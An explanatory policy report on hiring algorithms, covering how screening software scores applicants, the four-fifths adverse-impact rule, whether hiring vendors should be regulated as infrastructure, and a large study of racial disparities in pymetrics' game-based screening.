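# Hiring algorithms as national labour-market infrastructure: oversight, audit rights and public accountability

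## How hiring software decides who is seen

Hiring software advertises jobs to applicants, or filters, scores, ranks or interviews them. Specialist vendors build it and supply it to employers, who use it mostly for screening, the early stage at which an employer passes some applications on to a person and sets the others aside. The OECD working paper *Artificial intelligence and labour market matching* reports that recruiters, job boards and employment services use it for tasks ranging from writing job descriptions to analysing recorded interviews. Much of the reason for using it is the volume of applications. The average job posting draws more than a hundred candidates, according to counts cited in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), and openings at very large firms draw thousands.

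Many employers buy hiring software from the same few vendors, so one vendor's scoring method can affect a person's chances at many firms at once. This is the argument for the law to treat hiring software as shared infrastructure rather than as each employer's private tool. To judge that argument, one has to know what happens to an application and who controls each step.

### Advertisement, form and filter

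The process starts before anyone applies. The employer writes a job description, sometimes with a language model, and posts it on its own site, on job boards and through advertising networks. The employer picks the channel, but the platform's algorithms largely determine who sees the vacancy, because they rank openings for jobseekers and jobseekers for recruiters. People also hear of jobs through contacts, and Fabris and colleagues describe a professional network whose contact-suggestion system recommended women less often than men with similar success rates. Jobseekers have no way of noticing the advertisements that do not reach them.

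Her application then goes into the employer's applicant tracking system, the database and workflow software used to receive and handle applications. The software does not assess applicants by itself, but the employer can add filters for a degree, a licence or a minimum number of years in a similar post. These filters don't need machine learning. ERE's *Are Evil ATS Robots Secretly Eating People's Resumes*, a trade commentary, holds the employers who set them responsible. In a 2021 survey by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, reported by HR Dive, 88% of employers said their process rejected qualified high-skill candidates for not matching the criteria exactly, and 94% said the same of middle-skill candidates.

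The application form may also include knockout questions, which rule out applicants who answer wrongly. The campaign group Privacy International tried such questions in January and February 2026, when it tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, with invented candidates. Its *Humanless Resources* describes a Talenteria question about programming languages for which the expected answer was a list of five. The test candidates named Rust, C++, Python and others, and got one star out of four and the label "No match", partly because Java and C# were missing. Talenteria replied that employers should keep such questions for strict requirements such as a work permit. Chatbots can also ask screening questions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used a chatbot from the vendor Paradox to ask jobseekers three to five eligibility questions before letting them into a virtual job fair,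 as its press secretary confirmed in Just Security's *What's to Stop Algorithm-Driven Recruiters From Rejecting Able Federal Workers*. In both cases, applicants are not shown the answers the employer wants.

### From résumé to score

Software next parses the résumé, extracting job titles, dates and qualifications from free text and writing them into fields. Applicants rarely see the result, so they usually cannot correct a misread date. SHRM, the main US association of human-resources professionals, lists parsing as a typical use of AI in its members' work.

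Hiring software often scores applicants against the job description. Manatal expresses the match as a percentage and Talenteria as a mark out of ten. Privacy International checked how stable these scores were by submitting ten identical CVs for each of two jobs. Talenteria gave the same legal officer CV marks from 5.5 to 7.23. Under the cut-off of 6 that the testers later set, that CV could have gone to either the interview pile or the "Reject" folder. The system also sorted candidates inconsistently, putting only two of several technologist candidates who scored 2.83 in that folder. CVs generated by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones on both platforms, even with template placeholders left where a degree should be.

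These results come from free trials of two products, Talenteria and Manatal. Talenteria says it has since changed its scoring logic and underlying model, and Manatal did not respond. The exact numbers probably no longer hold, but if identical candidates' scores vary by more than a point and a half, a hard cutoff can still give them different outcomes.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) distinguishes estimating whether someone meets a job's requirements from predicting whether she will reply to a recruiter or recommending an interview. Vendors can present any of these as a match, so a match score of 78 may mean different things in two products.

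The other common yardstick is the people who already hold the job. The best-documented case is pymetrics, a vendor whose records for 2018 to 2022 Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained for a study of what happens when one vendor screens for many employers. Their account shows how a score becomes a decision:

1. The employer picks at least 50 current employees in the role. Their results on a set of short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed, serve as the positive examples.
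2. Random profiles from the pymetrics database serve as the negative examples, and the company trains a model to tell the two groups apart.
3. An applicant plays the games, and the model gives her a score between 0 and 1. Roughly, the score expresses how far her play resembles that of the chosen employees and not that of a random profile.
4. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend".

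Some clients prefer a traffic-light display or five tiers, but the principle is the same. An applicant at 0.49 gets the same label as one at 0.05. The employer influences the result mainly by choosing the fifty. The model learns to look for people who play like them, whether the employer picked its best performers or whoever was available. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict success in the job.

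### Tests and automated interviews

Besides games like these, automated tests include asynchronous video interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions with no interviewer present and a model scores the recording. Fabris and colleagues write that, depending on the product, the model may use the applicant's words, tone of voice or facial expressions. HireVue, one of the largest vendors, stopped analysing faces in 2021 after a public outcry.

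Talenteria's version has a synthetic interviewer. Privacy International gave it the same scripted answers over 16 sessions, and the marks for the legal officer interview ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. In several sessions the bot repeated a question or stalled until the candidate prompted it. The recruiter gets a recording, a transcript and the mark, but the applicant doesn't know which features of the interview counted. This matters a good deal for some disabled applicants, who can ask for a different kind of assessment but, as the Just Security article points out, have to know enough about the algorithm to realise that they need one.

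### What the recruiter opens

The order of these steps varies, but they usually end with a recruiter viewing candidates on a screen, sorted into folders or ranked, each with a score and often a short written summary. How much the score matters depends on the number of applications. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and the models marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend". For a vacancy of that size, nobody is likely to read about a thousand of the applications, and Bommasani and colleagues treat the label as equivalent to rejection. Recruiters look further down the list in smaller pools. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants in the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

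Vendors stress that people stay in charge. Talenteria told Privacy International that it does not intend its product to be the sole basis for a rejection. When Privacy International tested two platforms, recruiters could move candidates between folders by hand but could not change a candidate's score on either one, so the next recruiter to open the file would still see the software's score first. Talenteria has since added an override.

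At this point the applicant sees almost nothing except the outcome, which is an interview, a rejection or silence. Privacy International looked on both companies' websites for a way to challenge a score and found none.

Some newer products blur these stages. Zhao and Wei use the term "recruiting agent" for a system that tracks a case, looks things up with tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. None of the 40 works they coded established that such a system can safely make the final employment decision. Employers also use software later, for background checks and pay offers, but by then the pool of candidates is already small.

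### Measuring who gets through

Since the cut-off divides people into two piles, one can count who lands in which. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job:

| | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
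| Group A | 600 | 360 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.75 |

Adverse impact means an impact ratio below 0.8 together with a statistically significant gap. The 0.8 is the US "four-fifths" rule of thumb. For significance, Bommasani and colleagues use the standard test for two proportions:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $s$ is a group's selection rate, $n$ is its number of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both groups combined, 54% in the example. This gives a $z$ of about 4.7, far above the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the example shows adverse impact. With a tenth of the applicants and the same percentages, the ratio is still 0.75, but $z$ falls to about 1.5 and the gap could be due to chance.

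The ratio also depends on the cut-off. If the employer raises it until only 120 people from group A and 48 from group B pass, the rates become 20% and 12% and the ratio drops to 0.6, even though the model and the applicants are the same.

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted with other federal bodies in 1978. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact, which an employer can answer by showing that the procedure is valid for the job. Smaller gaps may also count if they are both statistically and practically significant. Under a "bottom line" provision, the agencies will not usually examine the individual parts of a hiring process that shows no adverse impact overall. A screening tool that favours one group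 can therefore go unexamined if later stages even out the result. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) describes how developers now use the ratio as a compliance check for algorithms.

The guidelines are being withdrawn. A Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 called them unlawful, and the OPM, which manages the federal civil service, then removed them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC also planned to rescind them. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised to Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The impact ratio can still be calculated without the guidelines. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, as published by American Legal Publishing, contain their own definition of the ratio,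 which employers can also apply to scores.

### How common it is

Estimates of how widely employers use hiring software vary enormously, mostly because they count different things. Applicant tracking systems are close to universal in big companies. Stealth Agents, an outsourcing firm that collects such statistics, cites a 2025 figure of 98% of the Fortune 500. That figure includes companies that use the software to store applications, whether or not it also scores them.

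Automated scoring is rarer. SHRM surveyed human-resources staff in December 2025 (1,908 according to its main text, 1,722 according to its method note). It found that 39% of organisations used AI in human resources, as did 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees. Only 27% of all organisations used it in recruiting, which includes scheduling interviews and programming job advertisements. Stealth Agents quotes an earlier SHRM survey in which 44% of the organisations that used AI for recruiting applied it to résumé screening. Multiplying the two shares suggests that roughly one organisation in eight screens résumés with AI, though this is a crude estimate because the surveys are a year apart. It understates how often applicants meet such software, because the biggest employers use AI most and presumably receive the most applications. It probably also misses the plain filters described earlier,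 which few people would call AI.

Surveys of hiring managers give higher numbers. In a 2026 poll of 1,000 US managers, MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 73% said they use AI in hiring decisions and 65% said it filters out candidates before a person looks. Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report*, based on more than 3,100 managers, describes AI in use from the job description to decision support. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since the first sells help with résumés and the second sells hiring software. The breakdown in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* is more useful than its headline: 35% screen or rank applications with AI, 33% schedule interviews with it and 23% use it for pre-screening interviews.

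A 2021 Harvard and Accenture survey found that over 90% of the employers surveyed used recruiting software to filter or rank applicants for middle- and high-skill jobs, according to IFLScience's *Automated Recruiting Systems Are Dismissing Millions of Talented Applicants, Says Report*. Software that only screened for a degree would count. The figure is now widely cited without this context, and Bommasani and colleagues give it as the share of US employers that rely on hiring algorithms.

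Client lists also need careful reading, because a client may buy a platform without using its scoring. According to a count cited by Bommasani and colleagues, HireVue's customers in May 2023 included more than three in five Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten biggest US federal agencies. By 2024 HireVue claimed more than 1,150 clients, Harver, which now owns pymetrics, more than 1,300, and Paradox 1,000. But the US Air Force told Just Security that it used HireVue to coordinate interviews, and two other agencies said they were not using its AI features.

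Hiring software can be seen as each employer's own tool or as a shared system in which the public has a stake. Much of the evidence here supports the first view, since the employer writes the criteria, chooses the model employees and can open any file. The pymetrics records support the second. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the company kept each applicant's results and used them again if she applied to any other client within 330 days. An hour of games played for a bank could therefore count months later in an application to a manufacturer.

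## What counts as infrastructure, and whether hiring software does

Water mains, railways and telephone lines count as infrastructure on almost any definition, and governments have long imposed duties on the companies that run them. Hiring software is a harder case. Those who argue for treating it the same way define infrastructure as a shared system that many people need, that is hard to avoid, and whose failures or terms of access have widespread effects. That definition draws on a legal theory and an economic one, and hiring software fits the legal theory better.

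### Scale, necessity and vulnerability

The legal theory comes mainly from K. Sabeel Rahman, a law professor at Cornell. He wants to revive public utility regulation, which leaves a service in private hands but imposes duties such as equal access, fair terms and supervision. *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018) proposes applying it to any good that meets the conditions of scale, necessity and vulnerability. Frank Pasquale quotes a fuller version of these conditions in a review for the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Scale means that supply works better when suppliers are large, so some concentration makes sense. Necessity means that the good makes a wide variety of other activities possible, and vulnerability means that people who lose access to it are open to exploitation or subordination. A water company meets all three conditions because a second set of pipes would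 be wasteful, households need water for many everyday activities, and a household threatened with disconnection may accept unfair terms.

Rahman's *Infrastructural Regulation* (2018) proposes regulatory oversight, "firewalls" and public options. A firewall separates the essential service from business that could corrupt it, and a public option is a basic state-run version that competes with the private ones. Rahman's *The New Utilities* (2018) lists public obligations, such as a ban on discrimination, instead of oversight. In hiring, a regulator could inspect scoring models, a firewall could stop a vendor from selling jobseekers coaching for its own tests, and the state could run its own matching service.

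Rahman's *Regulating Informational Infrastructure* (2018) also describes the kinds of power that internet platforms hold. A company with transmission power controls the flow of goods or data, as Amazon does with its warehouses and deliveries. Google has gatekeeping power over the web because most people enter it through Google's search page, even though Google doesn't own the sites they find there. Scoring power belongs to whoever produces ratings that others act on. Rahman's examples, in an essay reprinted as *Technological Power in the Networked Age*, include employers who screen applicants for the likelihood that they will quit, and judges who use risk scores in bail decisions. A vendor with scoring power can influence hiring without having any jobs to offer, because employers rely on its scores.

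### Shared resources and their spillovers

The economic theory is Brett Frischmann's. Frischmann (2005), in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, defines infrastructure by how people use it and not by how companies supply it. A resource qualifies if it meets these criteria:

1. One person's use can leave as much for the next. Economists call such a good nonrival. A road is nonrival until it gets crowded.
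2. People want it mainly for what they can produce with it.
3. They can produce a wide range of things with it, including things that no market prices.

A road is valuable mostly for the commerce, work and recreation it makes possible. Many of those benefits go to people who never paid for the road, and economists call them spillovers. An owner who sells access to the highest bidder will favour the uses that bring in money and neglect the others, so Frischmann argues that there are strong reasons to open infrastructure to everyone on the same terms. He thinks these reasons are weaker for what he calls commercial infrastructure, which is used to produce ordinary private goods.

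Hiring software meets Frischmann's first criterion, nonrival use, since scoring one more application costs almost nothing and takes nothing from the next applicant. Employers in every industry use it, but its main product is a filled vacancy at a private firm, which puts it mostly in the commercial class. A bigger difference from infrastructure is that only one applicant can get the job, so the job is rival even though the software is not. The spillovers that worry critics are also harms rather than benefits, and a government can tax or ban such harms, as it does with pollution, without classifying their source as infrastructure. Frischmann's theory does explain why the market price leaves those harms out. The employer pays the vendor for recruiters' time saved, and nobody in that transaction pays for the extra months a wrongly rejected applicant spends out of work.

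### Monopoly, essential facilities and other neighbouring ideas

A monopoly is a market with one seller, or one so dominant that it can set its own terms. Infrastructure can have several suppliers, and a monopoly on a luxury is not infrastructure. Rahman and Zephyr Teachout, in a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that platforms would need utility-style duties even after a break-up, because smaller companies with the same business model would behave the same way. Competition law is particularly limited in hiring because the employer is the customer. Even strong competition among vendors will be competition to please employers, and applicants may gain nothing. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey argues more generally that "digital gatekeepers" can affect individual rights that competition law was not designed to address.

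Under the essential facilities doctrine in competition law, as American courts have applied it, a monopolist may have to share a facility that a competitor cannot practically duplicate, if sharing is feasible. The US Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine. Because it protects rival businesses, it might help a scoring vendor shut out of a dominant applicant tracking system, but it would not help a rejected applicant.

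"Critical infrastructure" is a security term, concerned with sabotage and breakdown. US law applies it to systems so vital that their loss would seriously damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Losing hiring software for a week would inconvenience many recruiters but would hardly be an emergency, and critics of the software object to what it does to people when it is working normally.

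Digital public infrastructure usually means identity, payment and data-exchange systems that a government builds or sponsors for general use, such as India's Aadhaar identity system. A state-run job-matching service could fit this definition, but privately owned hiring software does not, however many people it affects.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument for public duties has five premises and a conclusion:

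1. People need paid work.
2. Hiring software stands between them and much of that work.
3. Many employers share the same software.
4. Applicants can neither choose it nor avoid it.
5. Its effects spread beyond any one employer.
6. Therefore the law should attach public duties to it.

Hardly anyone disputes that people need paid work, but they need hiring software only indirectly, because it controls access to that work. A critic might deny that they need it at all, since applicants want a job and would mostly be happy not to be scored, whereas a water company's customers want the water. But people depend on their credit reports because lenders use them, even though nobody wants a credit report for its own sake. The need for hiring software is only as strong as the software's control over access to work, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

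That premise is partly false for the labour market as a whole. People also find work through friends, small firms and agencies, and the survey figures suggest that only about one organisation in eight screens résumés with AI. *Manipulating Opportunity*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, acknowledges that online intermediaries are only one influence among many, including schooling, health care and employers' own decisions, though it expects their role to grow. The premise is stronger for big employers, and stronger still if it includes the platforms where vacancies appear. For *The Artificial Recruiter*, Larsson, White and Ingram Bogusz (2024) surveyed 100 Swedish companies with more than 100 employees and 10 large recruitment agencies. All of them recruited through large platforms such as LinkedIn and Facebook, and most did not think of this as using AI. The result for agencies is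 weak evidence because 40 of the 50 approached declined to answer.

### How far employers share the same software

Employers who share a vendor may have very little in common that matters to applicants, just as two banks can use the same spreadsheet program and make quite different loans. This is particularly likely if each employer sets its own criteria or, as with pymetrics, supplies its own employees as the model for a good hire. The third premise therefore needs evidence of how concentrated the vendor market is and how much of the product stays the same from client to client.

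Most of the evidence on concentration concerns applicant tracking systems. For its *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026), Jobscan, which sells résumé tools to jobseekers, inspected the career pages of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and counted the systems behind vacancies that its users had looked up since 2016. *Worldwide Applicant Tracking Systems Software Market Forecast 2024-2029, $M* (2025), from the market research firm Apps Run The World, ranks vendors by revenue. Pin (2026), which sells software for finding candidates, counted the systems that its own customers connect to its software.

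| Source | What it counts | Largest vendor's share | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobscan, June 2026 | Fortune 500 companies | Workday, over 40% | Top two: 52.4% |
| Jobscan, since 2016 | 13,130 companies | Greenhouse, 19.0% | Top four: 66.5% |
| Apps Run The World, 2024 | Worldwide revenue | iCIMS, 10.7% | Top ten: 51.1% |
| Pin, June 2026 | Over 600 recruiting teams | An unnamed system, 16.5% | Top four: 58.7% |

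The hiring software market looks concentrated among giant employers and fairly open elsewhere. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. Pin calculates an index of about 1,000 for its own sample, below the 1,500 it takes as the limit for an unconcentrated market. In the Fortune 500, Workday and SAP's SuccessFactors (12%) alone contribute more than 1,700. Pin's customers are mostly staffing agencies, which explains some of the gap. Workday claims over 60% of the Fortune 500, probably because it includes companies that use its other personnel software.

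These shares do not show whose software scores applicants, because an employer can attach another company's scoring or interviewing product to its tracking system. Jobscan notes that Paradox's chatbot, now owned by Workday, also works with SuccessFactors, Greenhouse and iCIMS. A vendor of add-ons could therefore reach applicants through several tracking systems without appearing in any of the counts. Public figures on the scoring market are little better than the vendors' own client totals.

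The larger vendors are buying the add-ons. Besides Workday's purchase of Paradox, Apps Run The World lists SAP's acquisition of SmartRecruiters, one of the ten largest tracking vendors, and iCIMS's acquisition of Apli, which makes conversational and assessment tools. In October 2026 Humanly, which sells AI hiring tools, bought the recruitment-marketing company CareerArc (Stan, 2026). The same month Dayforce agreed to buy Ribbon, whose AI interviewer has completed more than a million interviews (Dayforce, 2026). These deals put the tracking system and the scoring under one owner, which makes it easier for an employer to switch the scoring on. They have not produced a dominant vendor outside the largest companies.

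Suppose an applicant applies to ten Fortune 500 companies picked at random, and one vendor supplies hiring software to 40% of the Fortune 500. The chance that this vendor handles all ten applications is 0.4^10, or about one in 9,500. Overall market share is therefore a poor guide to whether one vendor can shut somebody out. But real applicants do not choose at random. A nurse applies to hospitals and a warehouse worker to warehouses, and if employers in one trade or town favour the same vendor, the chance that it handles every application is much higher. The useful figure would be each vendor's share of vacancies by occupation and region, which none of these sources gives.

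The best documented case of hiring software that stays the same from client to client is still pymetrics, which uses common games and reuses results. There is a newer hint from Ribbon, where Dayforce says that about 90% of its customers use the recommended default configuration. The defaults may still produce different interviews, because the software writes questions and a scoring rubric for each job. But customers who could in principle build their own process mostly use the vendor's. To that extent the third premise holds, and the comparison with a spreadsheet does not quite work, because a spreadsheet does not come with recommended criteria for who should get a loan.

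### Choice and avoidance

An applicant who dislikes one company's process can apply to another. Employers also have a reason to care, because software that turns away good people sends them to competitors. This is a serious reply to the fourth premise, but it is strongest where workers are scarce and much weaker where thousands apply. An employer sees how its hires perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed, so it gets little warning that the software is rejecting good candidates. When thousands apply, the software can reject a great many good candidates and the employer can still fill the post well.

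Applicants also cannot easily avoid a particular vendor. Jobscan's tool identifies the tracking system from a vacancy's web address, but it does not show whether the employer scores applications or which software it uses to do so. In practice, an applicant could avoid the software only by giving up the vacancy. Employers can choose their vendor, so the people who are vulnerable in Rahman's sense are the applicants, who are not the vendor's customers.

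### Congestion and other effects that spread

If software wrongly rejects an applicant, someone else gets the job, and the rejected applicant may be hired elsewhere. An economist could conclude that such mistakes redistribute jobs without reducing their number, and that they even out over a long enough search. The second conclusion depends on whether other employers make the same mistake about the same person, which the pymetrics records can help establish. One employer's screening can also affect other employers when they don't share a vendor.

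Frischmann's account of roads helps explain hiring filters. A road is nonrival when it is empty, but at rush hour each car delays the others. The authorities can widen the road, spread the delay over everyone, or keep one class of vehicle off it, as when they ban large trucks at peak hours. Recruiters' attention is similarly limited, and a strict filter works like the truck ban, saving recruiters time by excluding the applicants who fail it. In a review of Frischmann's *Infrastructure* (2012), Benkler observes that open-access systems do not allocate places by price and rely on other methods, most often queues. Applying for a job is usually free, so something other than price has to decide whom the recruiter sees, and software increasingly does this.

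AI-written applications could make the crowding worse. Tailoring an application used to take effort, which limited how many applications people sent and helped employers see who was keen. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer, an online marketplace for contract work. The letters became more polished and better tailored, but less useful to employers as a signal. The number of applications did not rise much, possibly because Freelancer's rules constrain applying. The study suggests that the increase could be much larger where applying is easier, and could overwhelm employers.

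The rest of the story is mostly inference. Applicants who fail a filter send more applications, other employers who receive them tighten their own filters, and everyone ends up with more work and less information. This is plausible, and Privacy International's finding that CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human ones gives applicants a reason to use AI. But the available counts of applications do not separate those written with AI, and they vary too much to show a trend. Jobscan cites an average of 250 applicants per corporate vacancy, and a 2024 industry report with 212 applications per hire in the car trade and 25 in hospitality. None of these sources measures whether employers filter harder because of AI-written applications.

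If the spiral is real, it supports the fifth premise but weakens the case for rules aimed at shared vendors, because employers that each used a different filter could produce it just as well.

### From shared system to public duty

The central duty of public utilities is to serve everyone. That duty seems to make no sense for a screening tool, which would be useless if it passed everyone, and this is the hardest problem for treating hiring software as infrastructure. The best reply is to compare the tool to an exam board, which does not have to pass every candidate but must mark them all by the same rules, correct its errors and let somebody check the marking. A similar duty would cover Talenteria's uneven marking of identical CVs without giving anyone a right to the job.

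Critics can still argue that discrimination law already covers the worst abuses, and that duties on vendors would burden small firms and protect Workday. Rahman himself is wary of relying on regulators because he expects industry to stay several steps ahead of any agency overseeing a complex system, so he also favours limits on what companies may collect or own. Even if the five premises hold, they show only a public interest in how the software treats people, not that regulating the vendor serves that interest better than putting the duties on the employer, who chose the software and makes the hire.

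### Five test cases

Rahman's conditions give different answers for different products, so it is misleading to ask whether "hiring software" as a whole is infrastructure.

| Case | Scale | Necessity | Vulnerability | Infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's in-house scorer | None beyond the firm | Low, unless the firm dominates local jobs | High for its applicants | No |
| Tracking system without scoring | Strong among large firms | Moderate | Low | Weakly |
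| Vendor scoring for 150 employers | Moderate | Depends on its share of a field | High | Sometimes |
| Dominant professional network | Very strong | High | High | Yes |
| Language model behind many vendors | Very strong | Indirect | Unknown | Possibly |

A company's in-house hiring tool can be harmful without being infrastructure. According to Larsson and colleagues, Amazon built a résumé tool between 2014 and 2018 that marked down women's applications. Amazon eventually abandoned it, but even while it was in use, a woman it rejected could apply to any other company without being scored by it again. Discrimination law is the natural remedy for this kind of harm. When one firm employs half a town, rejected applicants have fewer places to turn, but that problem comes from the firm's power as an employer and would remain if people read every application.

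A tracking system without scoring has transmission power, since it carries applications without judging them. It can still lose a form, misread a date or shut out a blind applicant whose screen reader cannot read the page. Requiring it to be reliable and accessible makes more sense than inspecting its results. Every team in Pin's sample used exactly one such system, so a rule that lets rival products connect might also be useful.

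Public debate is usually about cases like the vendor with 150 clients, and whether its software counts as infrastructure depends on who those clients are. If they were spread across every industry and region, most applicants would have plenty of other places to apply. If they were most of the large banks in one country, the vendor would control much of the access to banking jobs there. The same software could therefore be infrastructure for bank clerks and an ordinary business tool for everyone else, and a law with a single threshold for total clients would misclassify it for one of those groups.

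Among hiring software, a dominant professional network is most like infrastructure. It becomes more valuable as more people join, which makes it hard for a rival to start, and jobseekers who leave it disappear from recruiters' searches. It also fits Frischmann's definition, because members use it for selling, learning and keeping in touch as well as finding work. The main doubt is whether it is necessary, since people can find work without it in trades that recruit by word of mouth or a notice in the window.

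The newest and hardest case is a general-purpose language model that underlies many vendors' products. *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020) treated algorithms as infrastructure before today's chatbots existed, applying the idea to the machine-learning systems of Facebook and Google. *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (Bryson, 2026) argues that governments largely stopped recognising new utilities after 1980, while new ones have emerged at an accelerating rate. A model that anyone can put to almost any use fits Frischmann's definition well. In hiring, though, the vendor stands between the model and the employer. It adds its own instructions and scoring rules, and it can change supplier, as Talenteria did when it replaced its underlying model. The case for special duties would depend on whether products built on the same model tend to reject the same people.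 None of the market counts records which model a product runs on, so outsiders cannot currently tell which products to compare.

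## What happens to applicants screened by one vendor

If employers that share a vendor turn away the same people, a rejected applicant gains little by trying the next company. Bommasani and colleagues were the first to check this against real screening decisions at many employers, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. For some jobs, the models recommended Black and Asian applicants far less often than other applicants, although the averages across all jobs looked acceptable. More people also received no recommendations at all than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The evidence for the racial gaps is strong, but the repeated rejections are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs.

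### The records

The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most employers had annual revenue of at least $5 billion. The jobs were mainly white-collar, apart from a large group of labouring and warehouse jobs that drew about an eighth of the applications.

Applicants played either 12 or 16 games. Sarah Bana, a co-author of *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, told Smith (2026) that one game measures appetite for risk by having the player pop balloons. pymetrics built 555 models to score the results and often used one model for several positions. It also tried to remove group differences from every model, and in a study it funded, outside researchers confirmed this for the seven models they inspected.

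Vendors rarely share such data. pymetrics did so voluntarily, under a contract that gave it 30 days to read a draft and remove confidential business information. The contract did not let it change or block the findings. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the study (Lichtenberg 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will make other vendors less willing to share.

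The records contain the model's recommendations but not whom employers interviewed or hired, or how the new employees performed. They also leave out applications to jobs that pymetrics did not screen. "Rejected everywhere" in this study therefore means that pymetrics did not recommend the person for any of the positions it screened them for, and they may have found work elsewhere. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, in some cases because the employer had not let pymetrics ask.

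### Race, averaged and job by job

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore about 0.90, well above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. pymetrics' researchers and its auditor, BABL AI, had published similar averages. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers the 2022 records of clients with a presence in New York City, which pymetrics pooled and tested itself. The ratios were 0.915 for Black and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and BABL AI gave the company a "pass".

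An average of this kind can hide large gaps. Take two invented positions, each with 200 Black and 200 White applicants:

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) | 0.67 (Black) |
| Position B | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) | 0.75 (White) |
| A and B pooled | 240 (60%) | 240 (60%) | 1.00 |

Both positions show adverse impact, A against Black applicants and B against White applicants, and both gaps are too large to be chance ($z$ is at least 4). Yet when the two positions are pooled, Black and White applicants pass at the same rate. If A is an analyst post at a bank and B is a warehouse job at another company, the high pass rate at the warehouse doesn't help the Black applicants the bank rejected. The US guidelines were written to catch discrimination by a single employer, so Bommasani and colleagues tested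 each position separately.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to them | Missing recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The last column is the number of extra applications the models would have recommended if they had passed the group at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions. For Black applicants, this is about one application in thirteen.

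The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. It is a cautious figure because Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction for the gaps that hundreds of tests would turn up by chance. Without the correction, 136 positions show adverse impact against Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to the affected positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

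Unlike in the invented pattern, the adverse impact was mostly in one direction. It affected Black applicants in 82 positions and White applicants in only four, far too few to offset it, although Bana told Smith that the models roughly over-selected a group for some jobs and under-selected it for others. The average probably looked acceptable mainly because hundreds of positions with small gaps diluted the ones with large gaps. The gaps also varied by occupation, with 16.7% of positions in computing and mathematics showing adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% in sales.

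Very few positions showed adverse impact against women, and only one showed it against men. Black women fared worse than one would expect from the separate figures for race and sex, since 43.8% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. That figure compares their selection rate with that of the most-selected combination of race and sex, which is a stricter test.

The models had no access to applicants' names, résumés or race. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. She repeated a friend's remark that someone at the poverty line sees risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The models also learned from each client's current staff, who may not have been very diverse. The study tests neither explanation, and Bana says it contains no causal evidence.

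Adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether the tests were valid for the jobs, or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Some of the positions may also fall outside US law, because London is the most common city in the records. The counts are too low because some race data are missing, as the researchers say, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race differ from those who don't.

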